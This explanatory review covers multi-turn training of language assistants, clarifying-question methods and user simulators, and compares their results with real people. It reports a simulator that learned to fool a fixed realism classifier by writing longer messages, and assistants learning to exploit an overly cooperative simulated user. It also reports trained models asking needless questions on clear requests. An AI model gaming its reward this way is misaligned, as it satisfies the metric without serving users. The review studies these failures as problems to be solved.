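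The trained 8B model also beat Llama 3.1 70B at the fourth and fifth turns, by 4.2 and 3.2 points. The larger model was ahead at the first three turns and had the higher average, 61.2%.

In a second test, the user's questions came from existing datasets and stayed the same whatever the model wrote. On Anthropic's conversations, REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons with the untrained model, while the best baseline won 80.2%. On UltraInteract, a reasoning dataset, the figures were 79.6% and 73.4%. The model couldn't gain by drawing information out of the user, so the benefit must come from handling its own earlier replies better. Scoring the final outcome from stored histories made the model much worse on UltraInteract, with a win rate of 34.4%.

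### Later experiments

Newer work supports training on the model's own conversation histories, provided the simulated user behaves sensibly. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on maths tutoring and document editing, and scored only the final answer or document. Maths accuracy was 85.0% with stored histories and 89.3% with the model's own. In editing, overlap with the target text was lower with the model's own histories, at 26.1 compared with 33.8 for stored ones. The simulated user may have caused this drop, since the team warns that one without special training might accept bad edits.

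After the team trained the simulated user on recorded conversations, the results rose to 91.5% and 34.6. The maths gain over stored histories is clear, but the editing gain is smaller than the variation between runs. The recorded conversations came from a larger language model, so the experiment does not show whether real users would benefit.

Faults in a shared simulator can also spread from one project to the next. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) describes personalised teachers trained with the student and reward models from Education Dialogue. If that reward model over-rewards enthusiasm, the new teachers will probably learn to be enthusiastic too.

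*The Assistance Dilemma* (October 2026) is more careful to separate gains on the training objective from gains in teaching quality. Its tutors, of up to 27 billion parameters, were trained by multi-turn reinforcement learning with a simulated student who takes a test after the lesson. The 27B tutor's score on the training objective rose from 0.22 to 0.29, which the paper treats only as evidence that training improved the objective. It bases its claims about teaching quality on outside tests, one of which uses a reward model that was not used in training. It also reports an example of how an automatic score can mislead. An untrained 4B tutor had a low rate of giving away answers, but 70% of its turns reached the student empty.

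There is less agreement that feedback should wait until the end of the conversation. Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, kept self-play but used a preference at every turn. They trained Mistral 7B for three rounds with a small preference model, and GPT-4o mini rated the results from 1 to 10:

| Training | Preferences cover | Rating after round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
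|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Whole conversations | 6.36 | 6.33 | 5.39 |
| SPPO, another self-play method | Whole conversations | 6.48 | 6.54 | 6.58 |
| Wu and colleagues' first method | Each turn | 6.63 | 6.74 | 6.73 |

The untrained model scored 6.22, and a second version of the turn-level method reached 6.78. Wu and colleagues also tried judging each reply by preferences over the rest of the conversation. This helped slightly in the first two rounds, but by the third it gave about the same win rate as judging the current turn alone.

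They didn't compare their methods with MTPO. Their test, MT-bench-101, also uses user messages that are fixed in advance, so a reply can't change what the user says next and looking ahead offers little benefit.

That explanation doesn't cover conversational recommendation, where an assistant suggests items and a simulated user responds. In *Expectation Confirmation Preference Optimization for Multi-Turn Conversational Recommendation Agent* (2025), training on complete conversations brought limited gains. Comparing replies by simulating the rest of the conversation made the assistant worse, probably because the outcomes were so noisy. A method that built its preferences turn by turn did best, using 500 simulated conversations while the others needed 1,000 and 2,500. Users often react to a recommendation straight away, so judging single turns may miss less there than in trip planning, where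 the user may not discover a mistake until the trip itself.

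## What if single replies are judged by what follows them?

A developer can also label a single reply after seeing or estimating what it leads to. Because each label applies to one reply, this method avoids much of the credit-assignment problem and works with ordinary single-turn training. Researchers have mainly used it to teach models to ask clarifying questions, whose value depends almost entirely on what happens next.

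### Waiting for the user's answer

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) asked several chatbots who the highest-paid football player was. Neither GPT-4 nor Gemini asked which sport the user meant. GPT-4 named the soccer players Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, and Gemini named the American football quarterback Joe Burrow.

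They suspect that ordinary preference labelling encourages this, because annotators have to choose before seeing whether a question would have helped. Their alternative, which they call double-turn preferences, lets the annotator find out:

1. The annotator sees a request and several candidate replies, some of them answers and some of them questions.
2. The annotator answers each question according to what they meant by the request.
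3. The model writes a final answer using that information.
4. The annotator judges each candidate by whether it ended in the answer they wanted.

Several annotators do this for the same request, and the candidate that satisfies the most annotators wins. Suppose three of five annotators mean soccer and two mean American football. An immediate answer about soccer satisfies three, while asking which sport they mean can satisfy all five. If the model asks which season they mean, it still has to guess the sport, so that question satisfies three at best. Direct answers win ties, which discourages needless questions.

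In the experiments, language models acted as the annotators. The training requests came from NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches for which up to five people had each found an answer in Wikipedia. For each distinct answer, the team simulated a user who wanted it. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO and tested them on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA, which adds other valid answers to ambiguous searches. The 1,172 ambiguous questions had 3.7 answers on average, and the other 788 had one.

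The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of the expected answers it found. The models in the last three columns always ask a question first.

| Starting model | Answers directly | Imitates example questions | Adds single-turn reward-model labels | Adds double-turn labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
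| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Double-turn labels beat single-turn labels by 4 to 6 points, but the labels differed in more than timing. The single-turn labels came from a general-purpose reward model trained on 3.8 million chat comparisons, while the double-turn labels used the correct answers to the searches. In a fairer baseline, annotators would judge the same candidate questions without seeing what followed.

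The gain was also larger on questions with only one answer (about 7 points) than on ambiguous ones (2.5 to 5 points), which is odd if the benefit comes from working out what the user meant. The simulated user had access to the intended answer, so its replies could contain hints even though the team discarded those that named the answer. Someone searching for a fact usually can't give such hints.

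A separate model wrote the final answers in these tests. When Zhang, Knox and Choi merged the two models into one, Llama 2's score fell from 32.8 to 28.7, though Llama 3 and Gemma lost only about 2 points.

The team then trained models to choose whether to ask, but they learned when not to ask only slightly better than chance. The Llama 2 version asked about 56% of the test questions, and its choices matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time. Random choices at the same rate would match 52.1% of the time, and a separate classifier reached 59.0%. The trained model was better at recognising clear questions that it could already answer correctly, scoring 61.9% against 55.4% for random choices. Its F1 was also slightly higher than when the classifier chose, perhaps because it learned to avoid asking questions whose answers it couldn't use. But its F1 of 24.3 was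 far below the 32.8 of the model that always asked.

### CollabLLM

Double-turn preferences cover one question and one final answer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer tasks such as writing a document. They score a reply m with what they call a multiturn-aware reward:

MR(m) = average of R(h + m + f)

Here h is the conversation so far and f is one possible continuation after the reply. The average runs over sampled continuations, so this is an estimate of the reply's value, Q. R scores the resulting conversation:

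R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success compares the result with a known solution, for example by running tests on code. The second term subtracts λ for each token the user has to read or write. A language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. If λ is 0.0005, a 1,000-token conversation that succeeds fully and gets 0.6 for interactivity scores 1 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately writes code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't want. CollabLLM's first reply is a question about the user's preferences. A judge that saw only these two replies rated the code as more helpful, but the multiturn-aware reward was much higher for the question, because the question led to code that passed every test.

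GPT-4o-mini played the user in training. It knew the goal, but its instructions were to start with vague requests and make as little effort as possible. For each candidate reply, the team sampled three continuations of up to two further turns. They used the scores to train Llama 3.1 8B in several ways. The table compares the version trained by online DPO with the untrained model and with the same model prompted to be proactive and ask questions:

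| Task | Measure | Untrained | Prompted | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Similarity to the target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Documents | Interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Code | Tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Code | Interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Maths | Correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Maths | Interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

CollabLLM also wrote less, averaging 2,370 tokens in a maths conversation against 3,400 for the untrained model.

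Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 18.5% in task performance over the best baselines. The absolute gains are small. In maths, the improvement over the prompted model is eight more correct answers out of 200.

The interactivity gains are much larger but harder to interpret. The judge's instructions reserve the top score for an assistant that asks all the relevant questions. Interactivity was also part of the training reward, so CollabLLM received some reward for asking questions whether or not the answers improved the result. A higher score therefore shows that training had its intended effect, but it doesn't show that users benefited.

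### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM with 201 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each wrote a blog post, a piece of fiction or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, assigned at random, without knowing which. They rated the conversation every three turns, then rated the finished document and the interaction from 1 to 10.

CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%. Participants spent 10.4% less time with it than with the untrained model, a saving of about three minutes given that conversations averaged 28 minutes, and 15.6% less than with the prompted model. Of those who used CollabLLM, 57% gave their document the highest grade, 9 to 10, compared with 39% of those who used the untrained model. Ratings of the untrained model fell later in the conversation, while ratings of CollabLLM rose.

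This is better evidence than the simulated tests, because real people did the work and judged it. But the rules suited an assistant that asks questions. Participants had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant and were instructed to engage thoughtfully, for example by answering its questions. They had also made notes beforehand, so they had answers ready. Someone who wants a quick draft may be less patient. The writers rated the quality themselves, with no independent readers.

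One participant said CollabLLM made them think of things they had never thought of. Another complained that it asked for information they had already given. A user of the prompted model also complained about repeated questions, and a user of the untrained model said it just agreed with nearly everything.

### How far to look ahead

To test whether looking ahead mattered, Wu and colleagues kept all three parts of the reward but applied them only to the immediate reply. On document editing, this did worse than looking one, two or three turns ahead. Looking further ahead generally gave better results, but the team chose two turns to limit computation.

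They didn't test asking a judge to predict where a reply would lead, which takes less work than playing out the conversation. In the teaching experiment by Shani and colleagues, single-turn RLHF did about as well when replies were judged by their predicted effects as when the conversations were played out. Predictions might be enough when the judge knows the kind of conversation well.

A short window also misses delayed consequences. If the trip planner doesn't ask about the budget and the user notices the price only when paying, five turns later, a two-turn window won't count this against the planner. A longer window would include it, but the score would also depend more on everything else that happened in those five turns.

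Sampling several continuations reduces this noise. In the earlier trip example, the budget question beats the plan in only 54% of single comparisons. Averaging two continuations of each reply raises this to about 75%, and averaging three raises it to 84%. Training can tolerate some wrong rankings because it averages over many requests, but a smaller difference between replies would need more samples.

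This method requires generating much more text. Three continuations of two turns add up to 12 messages for each candidate reply, half of them from the simulated user, and a judge then has to score the results. Comparing four candidates at a single point in the conversation would take up to 48 extra messages.

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) did this work before training. For each request, a strong model proposes possible questions, a simulated user answers them, and the process repeats from each new state. When different routes reveal the same facts, such as asking about budget then dates or dates then budget, the method merges them into one state, which produces a map of possible conversations. A question's score combines the information it obtains immediately with the average outcome of the routes that start with it. Training then needs no simulated user,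 although the map can't include questions that the strong model never proposed.

Removing the look-ahead part of the score made the final answers worse. Their F1 against the user's full request fell from 0.64 to 0.58 when only the goal was vague, and from 0.67 to 0.60 when details were missing too. The amount of information obtained per turn hardly changed. Without look-ahead, the model apparently asked questions that were still productive but contributed less to the final answer.

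Another way to save computation is to score a question as soon as the user answers it. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, measure how much the user's answer helps a frozen copy of the model predict the correct final answer:

gain = log P(correct answer, given the user's answer) − log P(correct answer, without it)

If the user's answer raises that probability from 20% to 60%, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. Calculating the gain requires a known correct answer, but doesn't require sampling alternative continuations from each question. Training a 7-billion-parameter model still took about 22 hours on eight H100 graphics processors because the model had to hold practice conversations.

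When Li and colleagues scored the trained model's questions with its own current version instead of a frozen scoring model, its overall F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

### Charging for the user's time

A reward that counts only the final answer will favour any question that improves that answer, even slightly. CollabLLM discourages such questions with a penalty for each token, but the total penalty stops rising once it reaches 1. At the rate used for maths and code, this happens at 2,000 tokens. CollabLLM's maths conversations averaged more than that, so questions late in a long conversation may have added no penalty. Token counts are also a poor measure of the user's effort. "What's your passport number?" is short, but the user may have to get up and look for it.

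In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) give questions and words separate prices:

reward = accuracy − α × questions − β × words in the final answer

The model receives the penalties for each question (α) and each extra word (β) as input before it replies, so a developer can change them without retraining. Suppose guessing the user's budget gives an expected accuracy of 0.6 and asking raises it to 0.9. Asking is then worthwhile if α is below 0.3. The model can also offer a cheap plan and an expensive one in the same reply. If that also gives an accuracy of 0.9 but takes 50 extra words, it is better than guessing when β is below 0.006. Two plans might suit someone reading on a laptop, but a driver using a voice assistant might prefer a question.

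Berant and colleagues found that the trained model changed its behaviour predictably with the penalties, including ones it hadn't seen in training. To reduce the effect of luck, they chose the sequence of actions with the best average reward over many conversations, then trained on good examples of that sequence. They assume someone supplies the penalties, and leave inferring them from users' behaviour to future work.

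Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, penalise questions according to the effort of answering them. Their agents find the relevant parts of a program or research a question, and can ask a simulated user for missing details. Each question the user can't answer lowers the agent's reward by 0.1, and each one that would require work, such as inspecting code, lowers it by 0.5. If the user can answer every question easily, the agent gets a bonus of 0.05. Without these penalties and the bonus, agents asked more and more questions during training that were hard or impossible to answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) similarly rewards a software assistant's questions for seeking information that affects the task and that users can realistically provide.

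### Do trained models ask too much?

Without special training, models still ask too few questions. Zhang, Bao and colleagues took complete requests to a commercial assistant, removed details or obscured the goal, and gave the results to seven models. No model asked a question first more than 11% of the time. On the vaguest requests, GPT-5.4 asked 10.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6%.

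Training can raise these rates a lot, but often increases needless questions too. The table gives the share of requests on which each model asked a question. The tests differ, so only comparisons within a test are meaningful:

| Test | Model | Unclear requests | Clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a story | Untrained Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 10% |
| Questions about a story | CollabLLM | 53% | 28% |
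| Questions about financial tables | Li and colleagues' 7B model | 87% | 26% |
| Requests with details removed | Qwen3.5 27B, prompted to ask | 47% | 43% |
| Requests with details removed | Qwen3.5 27B, trained by Zhang, Bao and colleagues | 91% | 5% |

CollabLLM learned to ask clarifying questions while helping with code, and the story test shows that this behavior carried over to another task. It asked for clarification on more than half of the ambiguous questions, but the rate at which it did so on clear questions also nearly tripled.

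A model that asks for clarification on even a modest share of clear requests can ask many needless questions if most requests are clear. About 16% of the financial questions are ambiguous. Out of 100, the model trained by Li and colleagues would ask for clarification on roughly 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so most of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. Its training included a penalty of 0.3 for asking about a clear question, but also a bonus of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous one and a penalty of 0.3 for failing to. When the team removed these terms, needless clarifying questions fell to under 4%, but the model asked about only 17% of the ambiguous questions.

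The 27-billion-parameter model did much better at telling clear requests from vague ones, partly because its test makes them unusually easy to distinguish. Zhang, Bao and colleagues chose complete requests as the clear ones and made the vague ones by deleting information. On AmbigQA, which wasn't part of the training, the same model asked for clarification on only 16% of the ambiguous questions. They warn that their simulated user always cooperates, so the gains are probably an upper bound.

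People who used the agent built by Sun and colleagues had mixed views. Thirty-three participants with programming experience gave 300 ratings of three agents working on software bugs. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the others, and participants thought the number of questions was about right in 79% of its sessions. It got a better overall score than the same model before training (3.75 against 3.45 out of 5), but fixed barely more bugs (71% against 70%). Some participants complained that it asked too many questions, asked generic ones, or kept returning to details they couldn't provide.

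A model may also ask the right question and then fail to use the answer. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to imitate conversations about the same kind of financial tables. Before training, the models almost never asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous. Afterwards they asked roughly 70% of the time, but when they did, the Llama model's final answer was correct only 28% of the time and the Qwen model's only 18%. Some of these failures began with a poor clarifying question, since the simulated user gave no useful information unless the model asked about the missing detail. On the same benchmark, Li and colleagues' reinforcement-learning method reached an average F1 of 0.77 on the questions where its model asked for clarification. The figures aren't directly comparable, because F1 gives partial credit and the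 average includes questions that were already clear. Still, the result suggests that rewarding the final answer as well as the decision to ask helps a model use what the user tells it.

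## Do gains made with simulated users hold for real people?

MTPO, REFUEL and CollabLLM all learned from conversations in which a language model played the user. People are too slow and expensive for this kind of training. For example, a run of 200 steps with 500 five-turn conversations per step would need 500,000 user messages. At 78 seconds per message, the median in the study by Suh and colleagues, people would take about 10,800 hours to write them. At that study's rate of $15 an hour, this would cost over $160,000. Participants would also have to talk to a half-trained model, which may be unpleasant or unsafe.

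A user simulator avoids these costs, but the assistant learns whatever works on the simulator. In the trip example, asking about the budget is worth 7.5 if the simulated user always answers, compared with 5.0 for planning immediately. If only 60% of real users answer and the rest give up, asking is worth 4.3, so training has taught the planner the worse choice. Conversely, if the simulated user always states a budget in the first message, the planner never learns to ask people who leave it out.

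### How role-played users differ from people

The usual simulator is a general-purpose model told to act as a user. Developers train these models to be helpful and explicit, and this still shows when they play the person who needs help. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with people on τ-bench, a test in which an assistant deals with customers of an airline or a shop. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in the same 165 tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the assistant.

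When simulating users, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, while people were polite in 15% of theirs. Only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators often gave a full name, email address and order number at once, where a person might just ask for help with a return. Simulators also complained less when a conversation went badly and more often suggested another way to proceed. These differences make the assistant's job easier. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

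The team combined its measurements into the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores out of 100. Four of them cover behaviour: communication style, how much information the user gives, how the user handles clarification, and reactions to errors. Each is an average over several habits, such as how often a message is polite, and the score for one habit is:

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

M is the simulator's rate and H is the human rate. For GPT-4o's politeness, the score is 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100. The fifth score measures how closely the assistant's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people, on tasks grouped by difficulty. The sixth compares the simulator's ratings of the assistant with people's ratings.

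Comparing the three groups of participants with each other gave an index of 92.7, which is a practical ceiling for simulators. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. It did worst on communication style, scoring 45.1 compared with 87.4 for people. Outside the GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably better at simulating users.

Simulators also rated the assistant more highly than people did. GPT-5.1 overestimated people's overall rating by 18% of the scale. τ-bench's automatic check, which uses only the final state of a database, couldn't replace people's ratings either. Participants thought the assistant had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, although they couldn't see the database and may sometimes have been wrong.

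The participants also played customers from written instructions and had no flight or parcel of their own at stake, so real customers may be less patient.

The index also compares averages, which can hide serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, deliberately gave simulators ten faults, such as pursuing a different goal, dropping requirements or approving broken work. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of them, while three other evaluation methods each detected five or six. The index was developed for customer service, and these simulated users were asking for things like web apps and games, but a simulator that politely approves broken work would be bad for training in any setting.

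Two faults can cancel out. When the team made simulated users stop early, some of its own population-level scores rose, because the unaltered simulator had been sending more messages than real users do. The team's full set of measures detected all ten faults, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the team designed the set in response to these gaps. It then tested six simulators on 351 real sessions. No simulator was best at all three of ranking assistants correctly, matching the behaviour of users in general, and faithfully imitating a particular user.

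Better instructions don't easily make role-played users behave more like real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits moved closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AUTOSIM*, found a similar limit in conversational search. They trained a classifier to tell simulated messages from real ones and measured how often it correctly ranked a random pair, one of each kind, where 0.5 is chance. No prompt they tried brought the score below 0.85, but fine-tuning a small model on real users' messages brought it to 0.45.

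That difference affected how good the search system appeared. On turns where real users found little, the prompted simulator overestimated the quality of the results by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1. When prompted to write brief messages, it still overestimated quality by 0.087. The fine-tuned simulator had no detectable bias.

### Changing only the simulator

A more direct way to judge a simulator is to train an assistant with it and see whether people prefer the result. Suh and colleagues did this in May 2026, training copies of Qwen2.5 3B with GRPO and changing only the simulated user between copies. Conversations lasted up to five turns, and two judge models rated each whole conversation from 0 to 10. The judges knew the user's goal, which the assistant had to work out.

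All four simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest role-played the user throughout the conversation. The second started with a real user's first message and role-played the rest, and the third did the same with a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user. The fourth also started with a real message, but the team had fine-tuned the model to predict what users wrote next in about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models.

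The team first tested the assistants on WildBench, which has 1,024 tasks from real conversations kept out of training. For each task, the assistant reads the conversation so far and writes one reply, which other models check against a list of about 11 requirements. The assistant that meets more requirements wins the comparison.

| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
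|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | – |
| Role-play throughout | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play after a real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| The same, with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 61.5% | 68.4% |

The fine-tuned simulator produced the best assistant, which scored 7.9 points higher than the one produced by the simplest role-play. Starting from a real message alone gained 3.0 of those points. The full gap was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and there was no clear difference in maths or coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user.

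Using a larger model didn't make role-play clearly more useful. With a 32-billion-parameter model playing the persona version, the assistant met 59.2% of the requirements, and the improvement could be due to chance. Larger fine-tuned simulators did help. The assistant met 60.7% of the requirements when trained with a 7-billion-parameter simulator and 64.8% when trained with a 32-billion-parameter one. This may be because a stronger role-player only writes more fluently, while a larger fine-tuned model learns more about how people write.

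Suh and colleagues then tested the assistants with their 283 writers, who chose between two assistants' replies at each turn. The assistant trained with the simplest role-play won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so the training had no detectable effect on people's choices. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained one (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% against the one trained with role-play (53.4% to 61.1%).

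Participants often described the winning assistant's replies as personal and attentive to context, though some found them too long. They liked the complete drafts from the role-play assistant but often found them stiff and full of bullet points.

The role-play assistant seems to have learned to do well with an unusually cooperative simulated user. With the simulator from its own training as the user, it scored 88.5 out of 100, and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, the role-play assistant scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. The scores were similar, at 73.0 and 82.8, with a second fine-tuned simulator that was built from other WildChat conversations and not used to train either assistant.

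The human study is the best evidence that the choice of simulator matters to people, but it tested only the simplest kind of role-play. The persona version did better on WildBench, so it might have done better with people too. The team also trained only one assistant with each simulator, and the intervals don't account for random variation between training runs. Participants preferred one assistant's replies when they compared two replies to the same conversation, but the results don't show that whole conversations with that assistant led to better writing.

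Training an assistant with a role-played user can still work for real people. CollabLLM raised people's satisfaction this way, and Suh and colleagues took their role-play instructions from it. CollabLLM used a larger assistant model, a different simulated user and a reward for matching known solutions, any of which might have made up for the unrealistic role-play.

### Single-turn training on real conversations

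A developer with a large collection of real conversations can train an assistant without a simulator. Suh and colleagues did this with another copy of the same assistant. They cut off each conversation before every assistant reply, had the assistant write its own reply, and scored only that reply. They used the same judge models, scoring rules and training algorithm as before.

This method uses real users' messages throughout, while the fine-tuned simulator starts with one real message and generates the rest. But it has the usual drawbacks of single-turn training on stored conversations. Other models wrote the earlier replies, and the model being trained gets no credit for asking a question that helps only later in the conversation.

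On WildBench, the single-turn assistant met 61.0% of the requirements. It beat the assistants trained with role-play in 57.3% to 63.0% of comparisons and tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3%. All three role-play versions improved on the untrained model, so a comparison with that model alone would not have shown that training without simulated conversations worked better than role-play.

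The team also tested the assistants in full conversations with five simulated users, scored out of 100:

| Simulated user in the test | Single-turn training | Training with role-play and personas | Training with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play throughout | 87.8 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play after a real first message | 85.3 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| The same, with personas | 83.3 | 83.6 | 84.8 |
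| Fine-tuned | 80.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on other conversations | 80.9 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the single-turn assistant every time, by 0.9 to 2.2 points. The assistant trained with role-played users scored about the same as the single-turn assistant, or slightly higher, when the test user was also role-played, but 4.1 points lower when the test user was a fine-tuned simulator it had not trained with.

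Each kind of test favours one of the training methods. WildBench scores the next reply in a fixed conversation, which is what the single-turn assistant was trained to produce, and it can't reward an assistant for asking useful questions earlier. The tests with simulated users score the whole conversation, which is what multi-turn training is meant to improve. The tie on WildBench therefore counts in favour of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, but a lead of one or two points with simulated users is small.

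Suh and colleagues' human study left out the single-turn assistant, so the study's win rates of 58.1% and 57.3% can't show that multi-turn training beats single-turn training. On WildBench, the single-turn assistant did almost as well against the simplest role-play assistant as the winning multi-turn assistant did (63.0% compared with 63.9%), and people might have preferred its replies by a similar margin.

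### Simulators from autumn 2026

The weakness of fine-tuned simulators is that they lose track of their assigned goals. UserLM-8B, an earlier model fine-tuned on WildChat, scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute such results to trouble following detailed instructions. The same simulator might do well in open-ended chat but badly when playing a customer who wants to return a parcel.

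Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, addressed this with UserLM-2.0. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on users' messages and then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the user's requirements that the simulator mentions, and termination rewards it for ending the conversation once it has mentioned them all. Naturalness depends on whether a classifier mistakes the simulator's messages for a real user's. The team retrained that classifier every 25 steps. When they kept it fixed, the simulator over-optimised its reward, as an assistant can, learning within 75 steps to fool the classifier by writing longer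 messages over fewer turns.

Gul and colleagues counted a conversation as valid if it passed the quality check, covered at least 80% of the requirements, ended properly, and at least one of three detectors classified it as real. By this measure, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 14.1% for the fine-tuned simulator from Suh and colleagues, 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol with a role-play prompt, and 80.2% for real conversations. On requests with seven requirements, UserLM-2.0's rate fell to 13%, while the rate for real conversations was 82%.

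Fooling one of three detectors is a fairly easy test. A detector trained to recognise UserLM-2.0 gave its conversations an average 9% probability of being real, down from 25% before reinforcement learning. Gul and colleagues didn't train an assistant with UserLM-2.0. Training with the simulator that scored 14.1% had already produced an assistant that people preferred, so a simulator can be useful even when most of its conversations fail this test, and it isn't clear how much an assistant would gain from a better one.

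Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, did train assistants, and found much smaller differences between simulators. Their simulator writes down a private reaction and a rating from 1 to 5 before each message, and the rating can serve as the reward. Starting from a real first message, they trained Qwen2.5 1.5B with several simulated users and tested it on WildBench:

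| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 28.8% |
| Role-play | Separate judge model | 39.8% |
| Fine-tuned | Separate judge model | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned to rate as well | Its own ratings | 41.4% |

Naous and colleagues found that fine-tuning the simulator added 0.8 points when a separate judge supplied the reward. Suh and colleagues had found a difference of 5.1 points with the same 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and a real first message. The two teams used different judges, and Naous and colleagues used smaller simulators and scored every turn, so the simulator may not be the only reason for the gap. The clearer benefit was that using the simulator's own ratings took less than half the computation of using a separate judge with the same simulator.

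In the Meta paper *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated users more difficult in realistic ways. They used 2,155 conversations in which people had explained why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. From these, they identified 13 habits, such as judging an answer by an unstated standard, adding requirements late and not answering a clarifying question. They then trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator to show these habits, and report that it beats GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on the User-Sim Index.

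When nine other simulators played the user, assistants trained with this simulator scored 29.5 on average, compared with 26.1 for assistants trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. They scored higher with all nine, including GPT-5.6, a close relative of GPT-5.5. They would be unlikely to do that if they had only learned their own simulator's quirks. The result is more encouraging because, in the study by Suh and colleagues, the assistant that did best with unfamiliar simulators was also the one people preferred. But Phan and colleagues didn't test their assistants with people, and simulators can share faults.

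Phan and colleagues also report that a GPT-5.5 assistant completed 82% to 84% of τ-bench tasks when frontier models played the customer, and 63.6% when people did. Zhou, Sun and colleagues obtained the same 63.6% with human customers and a GPT-5.2 assistant. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the difference comes from GPT-5.5 being a better assistant than GPT-5.2, rather than from simulated customers being easier to serve.

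Even a realistic simulator can go out of date. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned their simulator on people's reactions to OpenAI's models from 2023 and 2024. As training changes the assistant, its responses become less like the ones the simulator learned from (distribution shift), and the simulator's reactions become guesses that the assistant can exploit. Suh and colleagues suggest starting partway through real conversations and simulating only a few turns, so that errors have less room to build up. But this can miss delayed benefits, as CollabLLM's two-turn window can. They also suggest retraining the simulator on new conversations between people and the latest assistant, which brings back some of the cost that developers use simulators to avoid.

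## Which tasks need multi-turn training?

Multi-turn training can help most when the user has information that the model needs. If the first message contains everything, as in a typical maths problem, training on single replies can work about as well, even when the model will get several attempts. Models also do badly when the user gives every detail but spreads them over several messages, though training can fix much of that without scoring whole conversations.

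### Requests that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete requests from existing tests across several messages. One request is a maths problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages.

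The team prepared about 600 requests across six tasks: writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software tools, solving maths problems, describing tables and summarising documents. Fifteen models handled each request ten times in each of three forms:

- **Full:** the original request in one message.
- **Listed:** all the pieces in one message, as bullet points.
- **Split:** at most one piece per message, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user and choosing which piece to reveal next.

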